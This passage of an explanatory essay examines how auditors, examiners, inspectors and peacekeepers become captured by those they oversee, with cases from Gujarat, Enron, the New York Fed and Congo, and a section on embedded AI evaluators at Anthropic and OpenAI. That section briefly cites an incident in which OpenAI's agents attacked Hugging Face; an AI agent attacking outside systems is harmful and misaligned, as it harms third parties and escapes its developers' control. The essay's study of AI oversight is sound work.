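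The changes also reinforce one another. If plants could still choose their auditor, an auditor known for leniency would find work even with some risk of a back-check. If nobody checked the audits, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. The result is best read as evidence that the whole package worked, and adopting only half of it would be untested.

### What Gujarat did next

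Gujarat adopted about half of it. In 2010, while the experiment was under way, manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never acted on them. The court refused and told the board to act on the reports, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks by academic auditors, but the change also needed the court's approval, which took until 2015. 3ie dates the new rules to 23 January 2015. By March the board's software was assigning auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials could choose them.

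3ie found that the board had still not introduced the back-checks as of 2019. Officials read the audit reports, but nobody went back to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the practical suggestions and left the rest for later. The accuracy bonus was not among the changes approved in 2012.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined the reformed scheme for a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, reviewing the environmental audits of 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. The chapter on the scheme, CAG's *Other important issues*, found that the auditors' air readings did not match those in the board's inspection reports or those from monitors installed at the plants. Only six of the audits estimated the total quantity of pollutants a plant emitted, and five of those calculated it wrongly. None of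 the audits was available to the public.

This does not prove that the auditors were lying again. The CAG did not say whether their readings were too low or too high, and pollution changes from day to day. The 26 units also included refineries and power stations, which are very different from the textile factories in the experiment. Routine back-checks would have helped to show whether the auditors were lying, but the board had few people to do them. In 2018 the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

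Other states looked at Gujarat's system but did not copy it. In August 2025, the national government issued rules for environmental auditors across India. The rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment, forbid auditors from having a financial interest in a plant and treat falsified data as misconduct. But they also list audits assigned by the company behind a project among an auditor's tasks, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that can come from how auditors are paid. Depending on the later guidelines, an industry could end up paying its auditors directly again.

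### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Outside Gujarat, researchers have mostly had to rely on changes and differences that nobody designed as an experiment, so a monitor that seems lenient may just have clients with fewer problems.

In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging companies for rating the bonds they issued. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average while it charged investors, but they rose after it began charging issuers, and the difference disappeared.

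Safer borrowers are a poor explanation for the rise in S&P's ratings after 1974, because Moody's ratings should then have risen as well and the gap would have remained. S&P's ratings also rose only where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, that is, on bonds likely to bring in larger fees or bonds with weaker credit. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously favour those bonds. Selection could still have made S&P look more generous than it was, because a company that expected S&P to be harsher might have gone only to Moody's, and its bond would then drop out of the comparison.

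The study provides less evidence about which ratings were accurate. S&P's ratings may have been accurate before 1974 and too generous afterwards, or too harsh before and accurate afterwards. Agreement with Moody's doesn't settle this, because issuers were paying Moody's too.

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that supports the same conclusion. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake.

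### Car tests and competition

Private garages carry out the regular emissions tests that New York State requires for cars. The driver chooses the garage and pays a fee that the state limits. A garage therefore can't compete much on price, but it can attract drivers by passing their cars.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car. The second result is close to a direct measurement of how much business a garage loses by reporting honestly.

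Selection could bias the study's estimate of leniency in either direction. Drivers who expect to fail may look for a lenient garage, which would fill lenient garages with dirty cars, lower their pass rates and lead the study to understate their leniency. But garages may also cluster in places where people look after their cars better, and a high pass rate there would partly reflect the condition of the cars. Researchers can adjust for a car's age and model far more easily than for how well its owner has maintained it.

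Nobody retested the cars, so the evidence of leniency comes from pass rates and, unlike the Gujarat back-checks, cannot identify individual false passes. But cleaner cars would not easily explain the loss of customers, which gives garages a clear motive to be lenient. The finding also fits models in which a second rating agency can make ratings worse.

### Who pays for a factory audit?

Clothing brands and other large buyers often send auditors to the factories that supply them, to look for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime or blocked fire exits. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

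Factories that pay for their own audits may have fewer violations to find, and this is a more serious rival explanation here than in the other two studies. A well-run factory might pay for an audit to help it win orders, while a buyer might pay for audits of the factories it is worried about. Statistical adjustments can account for observable differences, such as a factory's country or industry, but not for a manager's confidence about passing, which is not in the data. Without back-checks or a lottery, part of the difference in reported violations could be real.

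Apart from the effect of payment, audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the same factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men. The finding about returning auditors has its own selection problem, since a factory may have fixed what the first audit found. But those fixes should also reduce the violations that a new auditor finds at a second audit, so if returning auditors find fewer than new ones do, familiarity is a likelier cause.

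Training matters too, because an inexperienced team may miss a locked fire exit no matter who pays, so changing who pays will not prevent every missed violation. A buyer that pays for the audit is also not neutral. It has reason to want the truth so it can avoid a scandal, but it also wants its orders on time.

### The dam at Brumadinho

These studies measure tendencies across many reports. For a dam that collapsed in Brazil, there is also a rarer kind of evidence, the messages auditors exchanged while deciding whether to sign.

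The mining company Vale kept wet waste from an iron-ore mine near the town of Brumadinho behind a dam built partly from that waste. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, and the mud killed 270 people. Vale had hired and was paying the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, which had signed declarations in June and September 2018 that the dam was stable.

The danger was liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Engineers measure the margin against it by the factor of safety, which is the dam's strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0, the dam is on the point of failing. Experts advising Vale had recommended a factor of at least 1.3. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09, but TÜV SÜD still certified the dam.

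The engineers knew about the problem before they signed the declaration. In a May 2018 email, made public after the collapse, one of them told colleagues that the dam looked likely to fall short of the required safety factor of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not then sign the declaration, and that without it the mine would have to stop work. He expected Vale to pressure them by asking whether they would sign even if the dam did not pass.

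Brazilian prosecutors say that another engineering company, Tractebel, declined to certify the dam in 2018, and that Vale replaced it with TÜV SÜD for the September declaration. They also allege that TÜV SÜD wanted to protect its other work for Vale. If they are right about Tractebel, its refusal is the closest thing to a comparison in this case, because Tractebel was looking at the same dam and also had a client to lose.

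The email is strong evidence that an engineer felt pressure and saw a conflict between the result and the declaration, but it does not by itself show why the company signed. The engineers may have persuaded themselves that a lower threshold was technically defensible. The important question is whether they would have accepted 1.09 from a client that could offer them no further work, and the emails don't provide a direct answer.

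In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. After a long dispute over which courts should hear the case, a federal court accepted the charges in January 2023, which allowed a prosecution to go ahead but did not find anyone guilty. A Munich court held a first hearing in September 2021 on a compensation claim against TÜV SÜD.

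In July 2019 a Brazilian judge held Vale itself liable for the damage, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and other authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through stability declarations it had obtained improperly. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle that case in 2023.

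TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. It says that its subsidiary's declarations complied with Brazilian law and the standards then in force, and that Vale was responsible for the dam as its operator. After the collapse, Vale pointed to the declarations that TÜV SÜD had signed. The immediate cause is also disputed. A study for federal prosecutors concluded in 2021 that drilling into the dam could have set off the liquefaction, whereas an earlier panel commissioned by Vale's lawyers blamed a gradual build-up of strain and the loss of strength after heavy rain.

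## Can a monitor be captured without being paid?

The TÜV SÜD engineer who wrote the email could see that his calculation did not support the declaration. Often, though, nobody on the monitor's side notices a conflict. An auditor who hopes that a client's accounts are sound can let that hope affect how they read the evidence, and sincerely conclude that the accounts are sound. The hope can come from fees, but also from liking the client or working beside its staff.

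### Bias without a decision to lie

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process moral seduction. They argue that deliberate corruption is probably rare among auditors and that unconscious bias is far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion focus on the evidence for it and judge the evidence against it more harshly, without realizing it.

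In a 1995 study by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, pairs of participants read the same file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had claimed $100,000 from a driver. One participant in each pair would negotiate for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and earned a bonus for a close guess. When participants knew their side before reading the file, those representing the motorcyclist guessed an average of $18,555 more than those representing the driver. When they learned their side only after reading it, the difference was $6,936.

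The bonus rewarded accuracy, so the participants had no reason to lie in their private guesses. Most of their bias seems to have formed while they were reading. If auditors are similar, telling them to be impartial when they write their opinion would come too late to prevent most of the bias.

In 2002, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported two experiments closer to auditing. In one, participants valued a fictional company, some as the seller's auditor and some as the buyer's. They then gave a private estimate, with a reward for matching impartial experts, but those acting for the seller still estimated about 30% higher on average than those acting for the buyer. In the other, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. They were about 30% more likely to approve the accounting when they imagined that the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an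 outside investor. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman likewise found that affiliation shifted private judgements as well as public ones, and concluded that participants believed their biased assessments.

These experiments come close to the test for capture because they change only the monitor's attachment and keep the evidence the same. They also show that little attachment is needed, since nobody in the study of professional auditors had a real client to lose.

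Some features of auditing may strengthen the bias. People are more willing to approve a slanted proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, and an auditor mostly approves accounts that managers have prepared. Moore and colleagues also describe how small concessions can grow. In the first year, an auditor accepts a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the third year she accepts a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, she and the client are both hiding what they did, which is fraud, though she may never have felt she was choosing it.

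The four-year story is a hypothesis, and showing that the same thing happens in real audits is much harder. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that studies conflict on whether large consulting fees bias auditors. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for collecting more data before reforming the system. Moore and his co-authors replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk. They may be right, but the evidence is still missing.

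Some failures are conscious and can be explained without a theory of selective perception. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Lowenstein describe partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers who held investments in firms they audited, despite a clear ban and a warning that regulators would be looking.

### Why disclosure may not help

One remedy is to tell readers about the conflict so they can discount the report. In 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins. Participants saw each jar briefly from a distance, then guessed how much money it held with help from advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

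Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those rewarded for high guesses suggested about $20 if the conflict was secret and $24 if the participants knew about it. The participants' guesses averaged about $14, $17 and $18 respectively. They discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

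An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel entitled to exaggerate, or may exaggerate to offset the discount she expects people to apply to her advice. The experiment shows that disclosure can backfire, but not that it usually will. Unlike auditors, its advisers had no professional reputation to protect and no lawsuits to fear. Management And Accounting Web summarises a further objection from Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, that investors cannot accurately account for a disclosed conflict in their decisions. For example, an investor who learns that an auditor plays golf with the finance director still doesn't know how much to adjust the reported profits.

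Disclosure is more useful to someone who can go elsewhere. A patient who learns that a surgeon has an interest in an operation can see another surgeon. The public cannot do much with a disclosed conflict if only one monitor has been inside the organisation.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of overstating its profits and hiding debts in partnerships it had set up. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

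Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide income. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and wrote in their note of the meeting that its fees might reach $100 million a year. They kept the client, and the Enron scandal later destroyed the firm. Andersen could have managed without Enron far more easily than the partner in charge of the account could.

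Besides the fees, Andersen had an unusually close relationship with Enron. Its staff had permanent offices in Enron's Houston headquarters, and it took over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work. Dozens of Andersen accountants had gone to work for Enron, including Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer. Moore and colleagues say there is hardly a better way to create a common identity between auditor and client than to move people between them. Junior auditors in Houston worked with Enron employees whose jobs they might hold in a few years.

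Andersen's Professional Standards Group was further from clients than the audit teams it advised on difficult accounting questions. One of its members, Carl Bass, objected to several of Enron's transactions. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

Bass worked for the same firm as the audit team and considered the same transactions, but his career did not depend on pleasing Enron, and he reached a different view. He is the nearest thing to a control in this case, though an imperfect one, because a member of a standards group may be stricter than other auditors about every client. His removal is stronger evidence than his disagreement because it shows that Enron could influence who judged its accounts.

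Moore and colleagues conclude that groups like his need legal protection from their own firms. It is less clear how much of Andersen's failure came from closeness, since the fees and friendships grew together and either might have been enough to cause it. Former colleagues did not always protect each other. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president who had come from Andersen, warned Enron's chairman about the accounting in August 2001.

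### Examiners inside the bank

Bank examiners make it easier to separate the effects of closeness from the effects of fees. The US Federal Reserve has long stationed examiners at the largest banks. Those banks do not choose the examiners or pay their salaries, and cannot dismiss them.

In 2009, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed dozens of employees. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), his report described managers who diluted findings through consensus and layers of review, and examiners who were afraid to contradict them. One supervisor said he saw capture set in within his first three weeks on the job.

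The examiners had a practical reason to defer to bankers. They relied on good relationships with them to do their jobs and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help, according to the report as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. This is access dependence even though the law entitles examiners to a bank's records, because an examiner may need a friendly banker to tell her which records to ask for.

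Beim's interviews also support explanations other than capture. Some employees blamed the deference on a lack of seniority and training, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). An inexperienced examiner facing a confident banker may back down because she isn't sure she is right. Not all the managers who diluted the findings worked inside a bank, so moving examiners out of the banks would not have solved the whole problem.

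The New York Fed responded by hiring more specialists. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors pressed her to change the finding, and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, seven months after she started.

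Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one, examiners discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior colleague had called legal but shady. After a meeting with Goldman about the deal, one examiner, who had been offered nothing, worried that criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future.

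The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in April 2014 because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation that the whistleblower statute covered. The ruling did not settle whether she was right about Goldman. Segarra and the journalists selected what the public heard from the 46 hours of recordings, but the extracts fit what Beim had learned two years before she arrived from people with no part in her dispute.

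At a Senate hearing that November (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), one senator said that reports about the teams at JPMorgan and Goldman suggested a return to business as usual. Dudley testified that a supervisor is more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. A warden who works with the building's owner may well prevent more fires than one who only writes tickets, but that cooperation also makes it harder to tell good supervision from deference.

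The Federal Reserve Board in Washington had by then taken over more decisions about the largest banks, which put some distance between the people who knew a bank best and those who made decisions about it. More recent changes give examiners less support. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bank Exam Changes Spell Biggest Overhaul Since 2008 Crisis* (2025), the Fed and two other regulators announced that examiners would focus on material financial risks. In October 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked the regulators to drop policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticisms of banks, as Jon Hill (2026) reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If the threshold for criticism rises, an examiner who already hesitates to criticise a bank will find it easier to say nothing.

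### Inspectors who have to leave

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Federal rules require a plant to give them free office space and the same access as its regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff are not allowed to warn others that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally limits each inspector to seven years at one site, to stop them becoming too attached to the plant. The limit was shorter in the programme's early years.

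Shorter postings limit an inspector's familiarity with a plant's staff but waste more of her knowledge of the plant. If she needs a year to learn its layout, records and routines, that year is a seventh of a seven-year posting but half of a two-year one. Assigning two inspectors and replacing them at different times keeps at least one experienced person on site, though that person can pass on her loyalties along with her knowledge.

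Rotation also does not address pressure at higher levels of the agency. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors had known about acid deposits but had not pursued them far enough to find the damage. A few months before the discovery, staff at NRC headquarters, who did not share an office with the plant's engineers, had let the plant postpone a shutdown to inspect the lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that they had done so largely to limit the owner's financial losses, but the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

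No experiment has compared plants whose inspectors rotate with plants whose inspectors stay, so the seven-year limit is based mostly on judgement. Researchers have much more data on company auditors.

### Does a long relationship make audits worse?

Moore and colleagues cite several early studies in which audits got worse the longer the auditor and client had worked together. They recommend that companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule, partly because a new firm has no past decisions to defend. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American audit reform of 2002, requires the lead partner to change every five years, but not the firm.

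Later studies gave less support to changing audit firms. In 2002, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds found that company accounts were less reliable in the first two or three years with an auditor than in years four to eight, and found no decline in reliability after nine years or more. In 2004, Carcello and Nagy found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years with an auditor, and found no increase in long relationships. New auditors don't yet know the company well enough to tell which managers overstate their stock.

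Selection could explain part of this. A company hiding losses may quarrel with its auditor and hire another, so new auditors would have worse clients even if they worked just as well as long-serving ones. Relationships may last because the company is stable and has little to hide, which would make long tenure look harmless.

Mandatory rotation removes some of this problem, since companies have to change auditors whether or not they have quarrelled with the old ones. Italy required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of audited earnings was lower during the first three years with the new firm. This supports the idea that rotation discards useful knowledge, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the old auditors had stayed for another twenty years.

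The results for individual auditors are less reassuring. Carey and Simnett (2006) found that partners who had audited an Australian company for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might not survive. When an audit firm replaces a partner, it can keep its files and junior staff, so changing the partner probably loses less knowledge than changing the firm. But the new partner still has reason to defend the firm's earlier decisions and please the same client.

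Rotation is also better suited to reducing friendship between auditors and clients than to reducing auditors' commercial dependence on them. Plants in Gujarat had to change auditors after three years, but they chose the next one, and false reports remained common.

### Is an embedded AI evaluator like a bank examiner?

In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic compared the arrangement with the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*), but called the comparison imperfect (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

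The best argument for the comparison is that evaluators can learn more from inside a company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But a test of a finished model cannot show what an earlier version did during training, or whether employees ignored a warning about it.

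Bank regulators have legal powers that METR lacks. They can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. METR can investigate and report, but it has no legal power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar at the University of Wyoming, draws this contrast in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Obstructing a federal bank examination is also a crime, and a bank cannot end the examination because it dislikes the findings. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

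The New York Fed had these legal powers, and its examiners were still deferential. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings unresolved, and the Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix problems they had identified. An examiner's finding has legal consequences only if her superiors are willing to use their powers. METR's management has no such powers, but it can still support or discourage an employee who wants to publish something Anthropic will dislike, and Beim's report suggests that this support matters a great deal.

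An embedded evaluator may have an advantage over a bank examiner if it can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are confidential, and Beim found that excessive secrecy strengthened officials who protected the banks. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, so an outsider could notice that a finding was weak or missing, which is almost impossible with a secret report. But publication works only if somebody acts on it, and most of METR's readers cannot compel a response the way a bank examiner's agency can.

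American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they recently oversaw. No similar law covers METR's staff. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic auditing at Berkeley, points out in the same Chinese report that METR has concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI for years with almost no requirement to rotate.

Rotating embedded evaluators would be difficult because few people outside the developers understand frontier models well enough to replace them. Six people is also a small team. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Evaluators who can't read everything have to ask employees what is important, as the bank examiners did.

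At the other extreme, OpenAI's first arrangement with Apollo is for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months, as TheZvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That leaves less time for friendships to form, but also less to learn where problems are likely to be. The audit studies found that auditors' work was weakest in their first two or three years with a client. Apollo's staff may learn faster than company auditors because they are assessing a few specific claims, not a whole company's accounts. But four months is still short enough that they will depend heavily on OpenAI's researchers to explain what they are seeing.

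## How do peacekeepers become part of the conflict they oversee?

Peacekeepers can offer a party much more than a favourable report, which is almost all an auditor can offer a client. They control checkpoints, airfields, vehicles and helicopters, and they have fuel, food and weapons in places where people will pay or fight for all three. A peacekeeper can therefore serve one of the parties for months without writing anything false, as long as he leaves certain things out of the records.

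### Gold at Mongbwalu

Mongbwalu is a gold-mining town in Ituri, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Hema and Lendu ethnic militias had fought over it, partly for the gold. In April 2005 the UN mission in Congo (MONUC) stationed a company of Pakistani soldiers there, and a second company replaced it in September. The soldiers helped bring peace, and residents welcomed them. Even the BBC report that accused them of trading gold for guns, reprinted in the Sunday Observer as *UN troops 'traded gold for guns'* (2007), acknowledged this.

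In December 2005, researchers from Human Rights Watch and another outside organisation told MONUC that peacekeepers seemed to be helping foreign gold traders. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) took up the case in January 2006. Its findings are in *Report of Investigation* (2007), which conceals the witnesses' names and calls Pakistan "Member State 1".

The investigators established that a trader, his son and a gold specialist had flown into Mongbwalu on 12 November 2005 with a Congolese army officer. The peacekeepers' welcome surprised their pilot, who compared it to a meeting between countrymen. A local driver said he took the group to the Pakistani camp for breakfast and dinner, and that two of the peacekeepers' jeeps escorted them to a gold shop. On 17 November the trader left on a UN helicopter, using a form meant for Congolese army personnel.

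He came back on 1 December in a chartered plane, with an estimated $15,000 to $20,000 in cash. According to a witness with close knowledge of the flight, peacekeepers drove the passengers into town, and five or six others stayed to guard the plane. Nobody searched it or wrote down who was on board.

The company commander said he had met the trader only once, at the airfield, where the soldiers gave the man a cup of tea. OIOS did not believe him and concluded that peacekeepers had provided transport, meals and security during both visits, and that the commander had broken the UN's code of conduct.

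The company's records helped to hide this. Its flight register listed the plane of 12 November but not the one of 1 December, and its visitors' book had no entry for any of the traders. The commander suggested that his men might have noted the December flight on a piece of paper and forgotten to copy it into the register. OIOS thought a deliberate cover-up more likely. Headquarters could not have learned from the register that the December flight had landed.

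The evidence does not show what the peacekeepers gained. A Congolese intelligence official believed that gold dealers paid them for protection, but OIOS did not establish any payment, and a Reuters story in The Namibian noted that the OIOS report did not identify what the soldiers got in return. Private profit remains the most likely motive, because hospitality might explain the tea and perhaps the meals but is a poor explanation for an armed escort to a gold shop or a missing flight.

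The scale is also disputed. Human Rights Watch (2007) described a ring of Congolese officers, Kenyan traders and Pakistani peacekeepers that smuggled millions of dollars' worth of gold. The OIOS report gives only one quantity for these visits, an official's second-hand estimate of seven kilograms, worth roughly $110,000 at the time.

### Did they arm a militia?

The more serious accusation was that the peacekeepers had given weapons to the Front of Nationalists and Integrationists (FNI), a Lendu militia they were supposed to disarm. OIOS had two witnesses at first. One, a resident, had described five cases of ammunition, but admitted in a second interview that he was repeating a story he had heard in town.

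The other was an interpreter for the Pakistani battalion, who stood by his account. According to Human Rights Watch (2008), he said that a Pakistani officer had asked an FNI commander known as Kung Fu, "What about the weapons I gave you", and that Kung Fu replied that he had shared them out among his positions. But the interpreter had not seen weapons change hands, or any militiaman carrying one since the peacekeepers arrived. OIOS also interviewed community leaders and two FNI commanders, apparently Kung Fu and an associate called Dragon, and all of them denied the story. OIOS decided that it could not substantiate the charge.

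The two commanders then changed their account. On 25 May 2007, over five weeks before the date of the OIOS report, they published a letter saying they had supplied MONUC with gold and that MONUC had given them arms and ammunition. Dawn's *Peacekeepers helped gold smugglers* quotes the letter and says the OIOS report did not mention it. As far as Human Rights Watch knew, OIOS did not try to interview the men again.

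They were poor witnesses. Peacekeepers had helped to imprison them, their militia had killed nine UN peacekeepers in 2005, and they had apparently told OIOS the opposite before. Dawn reported that the UN's spokesperson called the motives of such sources highly questionable. But investigators who suspect a witness is lying can ask him why his story has changed.

Human Rights Watch also describes a signed statement that the OIOS report does not seem to mention. In it, a Congolese army officer said he had repeatedly seen militiamen disarmed one day and armed again the next, and he named a Pakistani officer who he said was secretly returning their weapons. The statement would not have proved the charge, because the Congolese officer seems to have learned about the returns from other people, and the militiamen could have rearmed from hidden stocks. The apparent omission still matters, because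 OIOS rejected the charge for lack of corroboration and the statement was at least an attempt to provide some.

In 2008, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline quoted a former militiaman who said he had seen seven boxes of ammunition arrive from the UN camp during a battle. An OIOS official replied that some of the BBC's sources had told his investigators something different. The charge that peacekeepers armed the militia is therefore unproven, and OIOS did too little to rule it out.

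### Was the inquiry buried?

OIOS also had trouble getting access. The BBC reported that when OIOS investigators went to Mongbwalu in August 2006, the battalion cooperated until the investigators tried to seize a computer. Soldiers then put barbed wire around the UN police accompanying them and parked two armoured personnel carriers outside their lodgings. The investigators left by air.

A separate UN board of inquiry recommended considering action against five Pakistani officers for obstruction. The OIOS report mentions this only in a footnote. Pakistan denied that its soldiers had prevented the investigation and complained about the investigators' attitude, but said it would discipline the officers for their behaviour.

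By May 2007 the inquiry had lasted 16 months, and a UN official told the BBC there was "a plan to bury" the report. Pakistan supplied about 10,000 troops to UN missions, more than any other country, and the BBC's sources said the UN did not want to alienate it. After the story broke, the UN promised a report in about three weeks, according to the United Nations' *Mineral Exploitation, Weapons Trading Claims in Democratic Republic of Congo Under Investigation* (2007). OIOS finished the report on 2 July. The UN has always denied a cover-up, most fully in UN News' *UN officials deny cover-up over peacekeeper probe in DR Congo* (2008).

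The delay is weak evidence of political pressure. Two outside reviews in 2007, which Human Rights Watch saw, found that the OIOS investigations division was poorly managed and lacked standard procedures and its own budget. Such an office might have been just as slow to investigate soldiers from a country that contributed only fifty troops.

There is better evidence for a second case, in North Kivu, south of Ituri. In February 2008, OIOS staff wrote a preliminary assessment of 44 allegations against Indian peacekeepers there, including that they sold weapons to a militia some of whose leaders had taken part in the Rwandan genocide. Human Rights Watch, which saw the document, says the OIOS staff found some evidence for at least ten of the allegations and recommended further investigation. Senior officials decided to pursue only one and cut the 34-page assessment to a four-page memo. The UN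 later said that OIOS had found no arms trafficking, but did not mention that the investigators had wanted to keep looking.

Both documents drew on the same evidence, so comparing them is close to what the test for capture requires. India was also a major troop contributor. The senior officials may have thought the allegations too weak, since India said nearly all of them were hearsay or lacked credible evidence. But a preliminary assessment only has to establish whether an allegation deserves a proper investigation, and the people who examined these allegations said some of them did.

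The UN's public account of the Pakistani case was also milder than the report. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, the head of UN peacekeeping, said the inquiry pointed to the possibility that "one individual may have facilitated gold smuggling" (UN News' *UN sends team to DR Congo to probe allegations of misconduct*). OIOS had concluded that more than one peacekeeper had helped the traders, although it recommended action only against their commander. The report was confidential, so the public could not compare the two until copies leaked and the US government released the text.

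### Who could punish the soldiers?

OIOS could only make recommendations. The UN's peacekeeping department could send a soldier home and bar him from future missions. Congolese law sets fines of $10,000 to $30,000 for illegally buying or selling minerals, but the agreements under which UN troops serve normally leave any prosecution to the soldier's own country. OIOS therefore recommended that the UN refer the commander's case to Pakistan.

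Pakistan's ambassador to the UN said that the findings might indicate "at best an error of judgment" and that his country would investigate, according to Dawn. Pakistan's military later said that its officers and troops had done nothing wrong. In May 2008, Human Rights Watch wrote that no Pakistani peacekeeper had been held accountable for the gold or the weapons, and Guéhenno was still waiting to hear what Pakistan and India had done. Lee (2008), a blogger at the UN, reported in *As UN Spins Reports of Peacekeepers' Congolese Gold Deals* that an unnamed official agreed the UN could only try to publicise Pakistan's failure to reply. Lee is a hostile source, but this report is consistent with what Guéhenno said publicly.

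Governments have a reasonable motive for keeping the power to prosecute their own peacekeepers, since few would send soldiers to a country at war if its courts could try them. But this means that punishing a dishonest peacekeeper depends on a government that his conviction would embarrass. The UN has no army of its own, so if it presses these governments too hard, it may lose troops it cannot quickly replace.

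Human Rights Watch suggested that countries hold courts martial where the offence took place. The soldier's own country would still try him, but witnesses could attend, and the people he had harmed could watch. This would help mainly when the government wants to convict its soldiers.

### Trade through besieged Sarajevo

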